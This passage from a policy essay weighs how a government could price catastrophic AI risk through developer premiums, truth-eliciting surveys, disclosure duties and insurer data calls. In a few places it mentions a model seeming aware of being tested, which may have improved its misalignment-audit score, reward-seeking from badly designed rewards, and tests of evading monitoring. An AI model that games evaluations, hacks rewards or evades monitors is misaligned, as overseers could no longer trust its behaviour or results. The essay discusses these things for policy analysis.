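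Trout's program would account for this problem by counting effective compute, but the fee would then depend on the efficiency factor, which an agency would have to estimate for each new method. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small training runs. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. An agency that examined only a model's design would miss most of the improvement. The factor can also change with the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger.

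A factor calculated from pretraining loss would miss what happens in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Their pretraining losses were almost identical, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a noticeably better loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a fee based on loss would have been higher for GPT-4.5 even though it was less capable.

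Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes models that keep improving as they use more compute on a task, even beyond the most they used on any task in training. A fee paid once per training run does not rise when someone runs the same model with ten times the usual compute.

More compute may make a model better behaved. Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. On an automated audit of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心. Kaplan called this preliminary, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score. A more capable model can also do more damage when it misbehaves, so the total risk could still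 rise with size. But Kaplan's worry about limits on pretraining also applies to a fee on pretraining. Developers might switch to smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody wanted.

Compute is still a reasonable way to decide which companies must join the program, provided the threshold keeps moving. (Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵ operations.) A charge on training also covers models that a developer uses only internally, which a charge on sales would miss. For setting the size of the premium, Kaplan's preferred measures look more promising: a capability score taken after training, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that Kaplan also wants outside auditors embedded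 in the companies, and these auditors could answer a survey about a particular developer. With these measures, a developer wouldn't know its final bill before training, but the government could collect an estimated premium first and adjust it after testing.

### When there is nobody left to pay

The derivation above does not depend on the payout. A developer takes more care because its premium falls when *p*(*x*) falls, whether *L* is a ruined power grid or human extinction. After an extinction, there would be no victims to compensate and no government to compensate them, but the developer would already have paid for the risk through its premium.

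A developer's owners and employees have a strong personal reason to avoid extinction, since they would die too. But that may not be enough, because they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk and would collect much of the profit if things went well. They may also believe that a competitor will take the same risk if they don't.

For extinction, then, the word "insurance" adds almost nothing, because nobody transfers a loss to anyone else. Trout acknowledges that one usual argument for such programs, that premiums reduce what the government later has to pay, does not apply to existential risks. For a disaster that people survive, insurance adds a promise to pay the victims and a contract in which the state can require precautions. The state should keep premiums for survivable disasters to help pay claims it may later owe, but it can spend the charge for extinction risk immediately, for instance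 on safety research. If a single fee covers both and the state spends all of it, taxpayers will have to fund the claims.

### Putting a figure on the loss

The usual tool for pricing deaths is the value of a statistical life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use values somewhat above $10 million to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At $10 million per life, the $1 trillion loss in the running example corresponds to 100,000 deaths with no property damage.

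The same method can produce a figure for extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world economy produces in a year. The premium is that figure multiplied by the probability of extinction, so for a one in a million annual chance the charge would be $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive. People accept trades like that when they buy safer cars. At a 1 percent chance the charge would be $100,000 per person. Most people own less than that, so the method no longer gives an amount they could pay.

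The $80 billion figure depends heavily on whose lives are counted and how they are valued. It values every life at an American rate, although people in poorer countries can afford to pay much less for safety. If the US government counted only its roughly 340 million residents, the charge would fall to about $3.4 billion. The figure also leaves out future generations, because the value of a statistical life is based on what living people will pay to reduce their own risk. Someone who thinks the loss of all future generations is the worst part of extinction would want a much higher charge, but data on wages or car prices can't be used to determine how much higher.

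The economist Martin Weitzman identified a related problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If the probability of a disaster declines slowly enough as its size increases, the expected loss can be infinite, and any finite answer depends on the size of loss at which the analyst cuts off the calculation. A government pricing extinction would therefore be making a moral and political choice about *L*, and the premium would depend on that choice. For survivable disasters, the value of a statistical life gives at least a rough figure that officials already know how to defend.

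### When a limit works better than a price

A high enough premium amounts to a ban, which raises the question of whether the state should simply prohibit the most dangerous training runs. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compared taxes with limits when a regulator is unsure how much it costs companies to cut back. A tax fixes what companies pay for each unit of a harmful activity but lets them choose the amount. A tax usually works better if harm rises gradually with the amount, because a mistake about the amount then does little damage, but a limit is safer if harm rises steeply.

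For AI, the choice between a premium and a prohibition depends on whether danger grows smoothly with capability or jumps at some point, such as when a model can escape human control. If it jumps, a developer that valued the next model more than the government expected would pay the premium and train it anyway. Pachocki's proposed limits work like prohibitions, since developers would commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A government could also combine the two, charging premiums for permitted training runs and prohibiting runs above some level of danger.

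Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. For AI, knowledge of the risk favors liability, because developers know their own models best. Developers' inability to pay favors acting before the harm, and so does the chance that they escape a lawsuit, since victims of a pandemic might never learn that a model helped cause it. Like a detailed safety rule, a premium acts before the harm, but it lets the developer find the cheapest way to become safer. However, the state has to assess every developer every year, including those that never cause a disaster, and liability mostly avoids that cost.

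### Wrong prices, foreign rivals and large firms

A premium doesn't have to be estimated very accurately to be useful, although a bad estimate will give developers the wrong incentive. In the running example, the developer buys the safety measure if its premium reflects at least 40 percent of the true expected loss. Under liability alone, it bears only 5 percent of that loss, because its assets are 5 percent of the harm. But if an indemnity replaces liability and the premium reflects less than 5 percent, the developer will be less careful than it was before the program. The government can remove this danger by leaving the developer liable up to the value of its assets and charging a premium only for losses above that.

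If the premium is twice as high as it should be, the developer would pay up to $1 billion for a measure that prevents only $500 million of expected loss. The developer would also assign safety staff to the wrong work if a survey overstated the risk of pandemics and understated the risk of cyberattacks, even if the total premium happened to be right.

Foreign developers would not pay the premium unless the law reached them. If the premium only moved dangerous training abroad, the home country would lose the business and keep much of the risk, since a pandemic crosses borders. A government could charge any developer that sells access in its market, wherever the training took place, but that wouldn't reach a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and sells nothing in the country. A premium of $1 billion a year would be less than 1 percent of Anthropic's cash and seems unlikely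 to decide an international race, but a charge of $80 billion for extinction risk could. Rebates would reduce the burden on domestic companies without weakening their incentive to be careful, but only an international agreement would give foreign developers the same incentive.

The fees might also give the largest companies some protection from competition, because they can pay $1 billion much more easily than a newcomer can. But liability alone favors companies with few assets, because they can't pay more in damages than they own. For the same 0.1 percent annual risk of a $1 trillion disaster, a developer with $1 billion in assets expects to pay $1 million a year in damages, and one with $131 billion expects to pay $131 million. A premium based on risk would end that advantage, and a newcomer whose models were less dangerous would pay less.

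The complaint is stronger when applied to the rules around the fee. Trout's survey requirement could make a newcomer wait up to a year to train a frontier model, and the discount for repeat participants would favor established companies. Neither rule has much to do with risk. The government could drop the discount and assess newcomers when they apply, but its estimates would be less reliable for the companies it knows least about.

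## Can developers be induced to report their risk honestly?

A risk-priced premium depends on an estimate of the developer's risk, and the developer's own employees are best placed to make that estimate. They know how a model behaved in internal tests and which safeguards are weaker than they look from outside. But reporting a higher risk could raise the premium their employer pays. Trout's program relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS), a rule for paying survey respondents, to make honest answers pay more than dishonest ones. The proof that the rule does this is sound, but its assumptions fit AI developers badly, and experiments have given mixed results.

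### Why ordinary forecasting rewards fail

The usual way to reward an honest forecast is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most, on average, by reporting what they believe. Under the quadratic rule, someone who reports the probability of an event as *r* receives 1 − (1 − *r*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *r*² dollars if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is *p* maximizes the expected payment by reporting *r* = *p*.

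Rewarding a forecast for its accuracy requires somebody to see whether the event happened and then pay. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that experts forecasting a global catastrophe have no interest in a reward that arrives after it. If the catastrophe makes the money worthless, a forecaster who believes its probability is *p* and reports *r* has an expected payment of (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*²). This is highest at *r* = 0, so reporting no risk pays best whatever the forecaster believes. Lehmann compares this to an employee who forecasts whether the firm will go bankrupt next quarter and can collect only if it doesn't.

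If the government survives and can still pay, the rule works in principle, but the wait could last decades and the incentive to report honestly is tiny. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 10,000 loses (0.001 − 0.0001)² of the stake on average, or 81 cents on a stake of $1 million. For a $1 trillion loss, the same false report would cut a developer's premium from $1 billion to $100 million if the government based the premium on that report.

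### How the Bayesian Truth Serum works

Drazen Prelec, a professor at MIT, proposed a way around this in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). The rule scores respondents against one another, so nobody has to wait for the event. Each respondent picks one answer to a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of respondents will pick each answer. Someone who picks answer *k* receives:

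score = ln(*fₖ* / *gₖ*) + α Σ *fⱼ* ln(*qⱼ* / *fⱼ*)

Here *fₖ* is the share of respondents who picked answer *k*, and *gₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the *n*th root of the product of the *n* predictions). The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term, the prediction score, measures how far the respondent's own predictions *qⱼ* were from the actual shares, summed over all answers *j*. It is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The weight α can be any positive number, and at α = 1 everyone's scores add up to zero.

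People tend to expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than the group predicts, because they treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose respondents who think a risk is above 1 percent predict that 40 percent of the group will answer "above", while those who think it is below 1 percent predict that only 15 percent will. Respondents who think the risk is above 1 percent know that the others will guess lower, so they expect the group's combined prediction for "above" to be less than 40 percent. They therefore expect "above" to be more common than predicted. By the same reasoning, respondents who think the risk is below 1 percent expect "below" to be more common than predicted. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) gives a similar explanation using people who do and don't cheat on their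 taxes.

Prelec proved that honesty is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that a respondent who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most, on average, by being honest too. The proof requires a group large enough that no single answer noticeably changes the shares. It also requires a common prior, meaning that respondents start from the same belief and disagree only because they have since seen different evidence. Weaver and Prelec doubt that real surveys meet these conditions, since even people who give the same answer make quite different predictions. AI experts probably violate the common-prior assumption more than most respondents, because many of their disagreements go back to basic assumptions about what AI can do.

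The rule also works only with categories, whereas a premium has to be based on a number. If one answer is "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", the premium could vary tenfold within it. The government could use narrower brackets, but then it would need more respondents to measure how popular each one was.

### What honesty would cost

Suppose a survey asks 100 people whether the chance of some disaster is above or below 1 percent. Suppose also, for simplicity, that everyone predicts 20 percent will answer "above" and 80 percent "below". In fact, 30 percent answer "above" and 70 percent "below".

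| Answer | Predicted share | Actual share | Information score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1% | 20% | 30% | ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405 |
| Below 1% | 80% | 70% | ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134 |

A developer that believes "above" and foresees these results would gain 0.539 points by answering "above". If answering "below" would save it $10 million in fees, the government has to pay more than about $18.6 million per point ($10 million ÷ 0.539) to make the honest answer more profitable.

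Trout's first remedy for the conflict of interest is to make the payments dramatically larger. The arithmetic works, but the government couldn't sensibly offer that rate to everyone. The 70 people who answered "below", perhaps honestly, would each owe about $3 million once the prediction score is included, so few professors would take part. The government could prevent these losses by paying everyone a flat $3 million, but that would cost $300 million for one question. Giving developers the high rate and everyone else a few hundred dollars per point would be much cheaper.

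The rate also has to rise with the amount a developer could save by lying. If that amount were $500 million, the rate would have to be about $930 million per point to keep the developer honest. Scores have no lower limit, because anyone who predicts a share of zero for an answer that somebody picks scores minus infinity. Survey designers therefore restrict predictions, for example by requiring at least 1 percent for every answer.

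### Independent experts and private information

Trout would survey mostly independent experts with no conflict of interest, so that respondents can expect most of the others to be honest. But this weakens the incentive to reveal the information that only developers have.

Suppose a developer discovers in a secret test that its model can evade monitoring. The discovery changes the developer's view of the risk, but not its forecast of how 95 outsiders unaware of the test will answer. If it expects 20 percent of them to answer "above" and expects everyone to predict 20 percent, both answers have an expected score of about zero. Even a small saving on the fee would then be a reason to lie. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes a similar flaw in a scheme for honest grading. When the reports used for scoring are unrelated to what a respondent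 privately knows, always giving the same report scores at least as well as reporting honestly.

Trout argues that a survey lets developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. But Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) gives them a reason to reveal this only if other respondents have seen related evidence. The government could survey several employees of each developer, who would know about the same tests. But because they share an employer and often own its stock, they might all have a reason to understate the risk.

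Experts independent of the industry aren't necessarily neutral either. Lehmann notes that these mechanisms assume respondents don't care how their answers are used. But researchers have a reason to overstate the risk if they want AI development to slow down, and to understate it if they want development to speed up. A few hundred dollars per point probably wouldn't change their answers.

### Collusion

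Bayesian truth serum (BTS) rewards people for honesty only if they expect others to be honest. If all 100 respondents agree to answer "below" and predict accordingly, everyone scores zero. When α = 1, the average score is also zero if everyone is honest. A respondent who breaks the agreement by answering "above" gains nothing if the survey form rules out predictions under 1 percent. Colluding would therefore not lower the respondents' average score, and the developers among them would pay lower fees.

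With a majority of independent experts, developers couldn't arrange this by themselves, but they could still try to distort the predictions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that a wider spread of predictions lowers their geometric mean and so raises information scores. If only ten people take the survey in the example, and one of them absurdly predicts that 1 percent will answer "below", the score for "below" rises from −0.134 to 0.305. The score for "above" falls to 0.246, so lying now scores higher than honesty. The saboteur loses about 2.6 points on the prediction score, but the other developers could secretly compensate them. In a survey of 100 people, the same trick raises the score for "below" to only −0.090, which is a good reason to keep the survey large.

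Trout proposes heavy fines for colluders and modest rewards for whistleblowers. These should deter written agreements and side payments. They would be less effective if five companies each knew, without any discussion, that low risk estimates benefit them all.

Trout would also forbid participants from polling experts just before the government's survey, because the rule depends on people guessing others' answers from their own evidence. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Prelec had recognized that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when respondents already know how common each answer is. But the program itself would create that knowledge, because anyone could use the government's published fee scale to work out roughly what last year's respondents thought.

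### Ignoring a developer's answer about itself

Another safeguard is to exclude a developer's answer when calculating its fee. Suppose the fee for a training run is the average probability reported by 100 respondents, multiplied by a $1 trillion loss. If everyone believes the probability is 0.1 percent and reports it honestly, the fee is $1 billion. A developer that reports zero instead cuts its fee by 1 percent, or $10 million. If the government ignores that answer, the developer saves nothing and has no reason to understate its risk.

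A developer's answer still counts toward its rivals' fees. If it reports 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, each rival pays about $91 million more, while its own fee stays the same. If all five developers do this, each pays about $364 million too much. Trout describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers could lower everyone's fees by coordinating but each does better by breaking the agreement. That makes collusion fragile, but the developers' answers are still dishonest, because they now overstate the risk instead of understating it.

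Using the median answer instead of the average would mostly solve this, because five exaggerated answers out of 100 barely move a median. But to reward individual care, the survey would have to ask about each developer separately, and the median would not help there. The government would be discarding each company's answer about itself, which is the best informed, and relying on outsiders and competitors.

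### Experiments on the truth serum

Weaver and Prelec ran the best-known tests. In the first, 133 people on two university campuses said which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to recognize those was a sign of dishonesty or carelessness. One group was told that the third of its members with the highest BTS scores would earn $25 each. In the control group, a random third would earn the $25. Half of each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The second test, with 117 people online, used 60 items and raised that bonus to 25 cents. It based BTS pay on the score for each item and showed participants their earnings after every answer.

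| Share of invented items "recognized" | Ordinary pay | BTS pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 1, no bonus for claiming | 20% | 14% |
| Experiment 1, 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no bonus for claiming | 24% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, 25 cents per claim | 55% | 16% |

These effects are large, and they persisted when participants had a reason to lie. But Weaver and Prelec deliberately made that reason weaker than the reward for honesty. In the first experiment, claiming every item would have earned a typical participant an extra $4.17, while the chance of a $25 prize was worth $8.33. The results therefore support the idea that a large enough payment can outweigh a temptation worth a few dollars. They don't show whether it would work for a company with lawyers and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

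Participants may also have responded to what the researchers told them about the scoring rather than to the scoring itself. In what Lehmann calls the intimidation method, researchers assure people that honesty maximizes their earnings but don't explain the formula. Most BTS studies do this, so they mainly test whether the assurance works, which it often does. When Frank and colleagues paid people extra for reporting heads or high dice rolls, the assurance reduced cheating, and showing participants their scores added little. Frontier developers would hire economists to study the formula, so an assurance alone wouldn't persuade them for long.

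The third experiment by Weaver and Prelec is better evidence on the rule itself, because they neither explained the payments nor asked for honesty. The 27 participants claimed fewer invented items as the experiment went on, apparently because they noticed which answers paid. However, the sample was small, and the participants could learn from 60 rounds of immediate feedback, while a developer would answer only once a year.

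Weaver and Prelec's other results also favored BTS. In a group of 70 people offered a bonus for claiming to recognize items, those on BTS pay claimed to recognize 21 percent of the invented items, while those who had signed an oath to tell the truth claimed to recognize 52 percent. In a vote on donating $4 to an arts agency, 44 percent voted yes when the money was real and 76 percent when it was hypothetical. BTS lowered the hypothetical figure to 47 percent. Lehmann reports that Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect in a similar study in 2010, in which 40 percent voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and 66 percent for a hypothetical one under BTS.

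Two later studies, with methods fixed before data collection, found no benefit. In *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, Schoenegger and Verheyen assigned 706 British participants to BTS, ordinary pay, a bonus of the same size without BTS, or the prediction task without a bonus. They asked seven questions on topics such as torture and free will. An earlier study by Schoenegger had found that BTS changed the answers to four of them. This time the BTS group's answers did not differ significantly from the ordinary-pay group's on any question, though the study could have missed small effects.

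Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten uncomfortable statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They expected Bayesian truth serum (BTS) to make people admit to more agreement, but total agreement scores averaged about 23 in the two BTS groups and 25 in the group without BTS. Paying one BTS group half its bonus midway, to build trust, made no difference. BTS may have made people more anxious to look good, or the researchers may have misjudged which answers people found embarrassing. The bonus was at most £1, so the study is weak evidence about large payments.

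The study closest to a risk survey, by Zhou and colleagues (2019), asked experts to forecast long-term energy prices. Lehmann found that its BTS scores made little sense. Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11 to 25 percent, or by 51 percent or more, got high scores, but those who predicted 26 to 50 percent got negative scores. An AI survey with several risk brackets could produce the same pattern, and developers could hardly learn from such scores that honesty is rewarded.

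After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann concludes that policymakers shouldn't use them yet. Trout cited Weaver and Prelec's study as evidence for the Bayesian truth serum (BTS). The two preregistered studies are less encouraging, although neither involved experts or large sums of money.

### Peer prediction and other equilibria

BTS belongs to a family of rules called peer prediction, which score a report against other people's reports when nobody can check the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the original version in 2005. Their rule uses a respondent's report to calculate how likely a randomly chosen peer is to give each possible report, and pays the respondent more if that forecast is accurate. Respondents don't have to predict anything, but the organizer has to know their common prior. Under BTS the organizer doesn't need to know it, because respondents also predict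 how others will answer.

Honesty is an equilibrium here too, but not the only one. Lehmann gives the example of a journal whose reviewers reject every paper. Their reports always match, so they earn at least as much as honest reviewers would. Gao and colleagues tested a simple version in 2014 with online workers who played repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would pay. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more than honest ones. A comparison group on a fixed payment was more truthful.

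That game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth in it took no effort, which favored the fixed payment. Still, it resembles the AI program in one important way, because a handful of developers would face the same survey every year and have plenty of time to learn which answers benefit them.

Later designs make honest reporting the equilibrium that pays respondents the most, usually by asking each person several questions. This helps when respondents care only about the survey payment. Developers would also care about saving on fees, so they could still be better off in a dishonest equilibrium with a slightly lower survey payment.

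The original BTS needs a large group, but Witkowski and Parkes found a version that works with three people and two possible answers. Suppose Ann answers the question, Bob predicts that 20 percent will say "above", and Carl also answers. If Ann says "above", the rule raises Bob's prediction to 40 percent, and if she says "below", it lowers it to zero. It then pays Ann according to how well the adjusted prediction fits Carl's answer. If Ann has seen evidence of danger, she should think Carl is more likely to say "above" than Bob predicted, so she wants the prediction to go up. This version could suit a survey of the few people who understand a particular model's safeguards, but three people can collude more easily than 100.

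Simpler rules have some promising results. Under peer betting, people bet at a set price on how many others will give a certain answer. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) let participants do unpaid tasks to collect evidence before guessing which of two boxes was the right one. According to Lehmann, people on peer-betting pay did more of these tasks than people on fixed pay, though fewer than people betting on the true answer. The researchers fully explained the payments, so intimidation can't account for the difference. But a separate test of a very similar rule found no effect on honesty.

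Recent work also applies these rules to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train them. It proves that honesty is the best policy when all participants share a prior, and that a large and diverse pool can make up for different priors. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* uses BTS scores from groups of 64 responses to train models not to tell users what they want to hear. Getting human respondents to understand the formula has been a serious problem, but a model doesn't need to understand it, because training can push the model toward whatever scores well.

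AI models would cost a government less to survey than people and could answer longer surveys. However, the developers who would pay the fees also train the best models, and could train them to give low estimates. Models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistakes, so estimates from a hundred models could be far less diverse than estimates from a hundred experts.

### A menu of premiums and retentions

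Insurers have an older method that doesn't require anyone to state a probability. They offer a choice between a high premium with a small retention and a low premium with a large one. Customers who expect few accidents will accept the large retention to get the lower premium, so in effect customers reveal their risk through the contract they choose. Rothschild and Stiglitz analyzed this kind of sorting in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976).

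Suppose a safer developer has a 0.05 percent annual chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a riskier one has a 0.15 percent chance. The state offers each a choice between full cover and a cheaper contract with a $40 billion retention, under which the developer pays the first $40 billion of losses. The retention costs the safer developer an expected $20 million a year and the riskier one $60 million. If full cover costs $40 million a year more, the safer developer chooses the retention and the riskier one buys full cover, so the state learns which is which.

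The state can't do much with this information, though. The riskier developer should pay about $1 billion a year more than the safer one, but if the price difference exceeds $60 million, the riskier developer will choose the retention too. The state also can't wait until developers have chosen and then raise the riskier one's premium, because developers would expect this and choose differently.

The judgment-proof problem limits how much prices on the menu can differ, because the retention can't exceed what the developer is able to pay. If *D* is the retention and *p* is the riskier developer's chance of disaster, the largest price difference the menu can support is *pD*. Even a $131 billion retention, equal to all of Anthropic's reported cash, would support a difference of only about $197 million a year. A menu is therefore useful for sorting developers when they can pay the losses, but it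 can't be used to price a trillion-dollar risk.

### Duties to disclose

The government could also require developers to hand over their evidence and punish them for lying about it. If concealment saves a developer *G* and the chance of getting caught is *c*, a penalty *F* deters it when *cF* is greater than *G*. For example, if concealment saves $500 million and has a 20 percent chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than $2.5 billion. California's SB 53 already prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

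Whistleblower rewards raise the chance of detection. The federal False Claims Act covers companies that knowingly avoid paying money they owe the government, so it could apply to a developer that lied to reduce a federal fee. It allows triple damages and gives whistleblowers 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. A company that underpaid by $500 million could owe $1.5 billion, and the whistleblower could receive $225 million to $450 million. The company would have reason to be honest if it thought the chance of exposure was above one in three. The reward would be large enough to interest even a well-paid AI researcher, unlike the modest rewards that Trout suggests for reporting collusion.

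Penalties can deter developers from misreporting facts, but they hardly deter them from misreporting their opinions about risk. An investigator can prove that a company deleted a test result. It is much harder to prove that its executives believed the risk was 1 percent when they reported 0.1 percent, unless somebody wrote that belief down. The duty to report should therefore cover test results, security breaches, near misses and any internal risk estimates.

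Trout prefers a survey partly because it should be cheaper than inspections and keep sensitive information inside the companies. Those are real advantages, but the survey's main weakness is that the government depends on the developer's own answer. It could depend on that answer much less if the developer disclosed its test results to a group of independent experts with security clearances, who could then estimate the risk themselves.

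### When an honest developer is wrong

All of these methods aim to reveal what a developer believes, but the developer may be mistaken. The mistakes are unlikely to cancel out, because of the winner's curse. In an auction for oil rights, each bidder estimates how much oil is in the ground. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most, so the winner often pays too much. Similarly, the AI developer that goes ahead with a dangerous project tends to be the one that most underestimated the danger.

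Suppose a project has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so its expected harm is $1 billion, and it is worth $800 million to any developer that carries it out. Five developers sincerely estimate the chance at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent, so their median estimate is right. If each developer must pay a premium equal to the expected harm it estimates, the first two pay $200 million and $500 million and go ahead, while the other three stay out. Although all five reported honestly, the two projects that go ahead should not, because the expected harm of each exceeds its value.

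A menu of contracts would have the same flaw, since an overconfident developer would choose the largest retention. Whistleblowers would have no dishonesty to report. Charging every developer according to the pooled estimate does help. In the example, a $1 billion premium based on the median would stop all five projects. This is a good reason to survey broadly, even if the payment rule does little to encourage honesty.

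A developer that estimates its risk at 0.02 percent may have better safeguards than others, and a pooled premium would then overcharge it. The government has to examine the developer's evidence as well as its estimate to find out whether a low figure reflects safer work or optimism. Pooling also can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares. If most experts underestimate a risk, Bayesian Truth Serum (BTS) will at best collect their honest underestimates, and the premium will be too low.

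## Who else could set the premium?

If the government can't rely on developers to estimate their own risk, it could turn to a public agency, a panel of forecasters or a market.

### A public agency

An agency can order companies to hand over evidence, and it can use classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI. Its main weakness is a lack of expertise. Trout concedes that an agency would find frontier AI as hard to price as insurers do, because nearly all the people who understand the technology work in the industry.

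The US government already uses insurers' expertise to estimate terrorism losses. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, it shares insurers' losses from a major attack. Every year since 2017, as part of a longer survey called the data call, the Treasury Department has described a hypothetical attack and required insurers to estimate what it would cost them.

The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) sets out a detailed attack scenario. Terrorists seize a cargo jet taking off from Dulles airport and blow it up 70 meters above a cluster of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia, with the force of 10 tons of TNT. Buildings within 100 meters collapse, and 40 percent of the insured workers within 500 meters die. At the same moment, malware shuts down a major cloud provider, which takes a week to fully restore service.

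The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) gives the answers by type of insurer, and they add up to about $14.6 billion. The cloud outage accounts for $12.9 billion of this, roughly eight times as much as the explosion. In the 2024 report, the answers for a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta add up to $10.1 billion.

Participation is high because the law requires it. The large insurers that responded in 2026 held at least 99.7 percent of that group's premiums. The rate for small insurers was 74.1 percent, but Treasury doesn't ask them about the attack. The U.S. Treasury's *Supporting Statement* (2025) estimates that the whole data call costs the government about $473,000 a year and insurers $3.5 million in staff time, spread over roughly 1,000 respondents.

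The totals are rough. Treasury told each insurer to assume that the attack hits the cloud provider whose failure would cost that insurer the most, so the $14.6 billion may combine the failures of several providers. It also includes only insured losses, which can be a small part of the harm. Trout lists two 2023 estimates for severe cyber events in the United States, one of $30 billion in insured losses and one of $1.1 trillion in economic losses over five years. They describe different events, but that explains only some of the gap. Most importantly, the totals exclude legal liability, which is what an AI indemnity would cover. Treasury tells insurers to leave it out because it is so hard to project who would sue whom.

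In August 2026, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit proposed a similar exercise for AI, in which officials would write detailed accounts of AI catastrophes and insurers would estimate the losses. They argue that insurers wouldn't have to start from nothing, since a pandemic or a blackout does much the same damage whether or not AI helped cause it. They also expect the scenarios to suggest precautions, even if the loss estimates are poor. Lloyd's of London runs similar exercises privately, but only 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700 or more in the 2017 federal data call.

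Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could trigger one another, and would therefore be much harder to model than a bomb in one city. They cite a modeled attack on nuclear plants, with losses above $240 billion, as an example of what the program can produce. That figure appears to come from Treasury's own work with commercial models, so it is weak evidence of how well insurers would handle a disaster of that size.

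The larger problem is that the data call produces only loss sizes, because Treasury doesn't ask insurers how likely the Ashburn attack is. If the chance is 1 in 100 a year, the expected annual loss is $146 million. At 1 in 10,000, it is $1.46 million. A similar data call for AI would leave the government with the same hundredfold uncertainty about what to charge.

An earlier paper goes further. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, would have underwriters estimate probabilities as well. Their starting point is a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period *t* is the sum of the losses from each event:

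*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

Here *N*(*t*) is the random number of catastrophes and each *Z* is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes happen at an average rate of *ν* a year and the average loss per catastrophe is *μ*, the expected annual loss is *νμ*, which is the full risk-priced premium. The data call helps estimate only *μ*.

The paper then divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Suppose the three groups have expected annual losses of zero, $600 million and $400 million. An insurer that relies on past claims would charge nothing. One that also prices the imagined scenarios would charge $600 million, which is still too little but much closer to the correct $1 billion. Writing new scenarios moves events from the last group to the middle one, so the estimate should improve as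 the exercise continues, though nobody can tell how much expected loss remains in the last group.

*Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters and describing each scenario's causes and countermeasures in detail. Every added detail makes a scenario less probable, but people often find a detailed story more believable, so underwriters could overestimate how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues instead expect the discipline of underwriting to restrain exaggerated fears. That seems plausible for loss sizes, where underwriters have data, but less so for probabilities, where they would mostly be guessing.

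Insurers have little reason to distort their answers to the current data call, because Treasury receives only combined or anonymous results and doesn't use them to set anyone's premium. If a similar data call for AI set developers' premiums, the developers would lobby over its assumptions, and an administration that wanted the industry to grow could choose mild scenarios. An agency could also undercharge for decades before a disaster revealed the error, and taxpayers would cover the loss, whereas a private insurer that charges too little eventually loses its own money.

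### A panel of experts or forecasters

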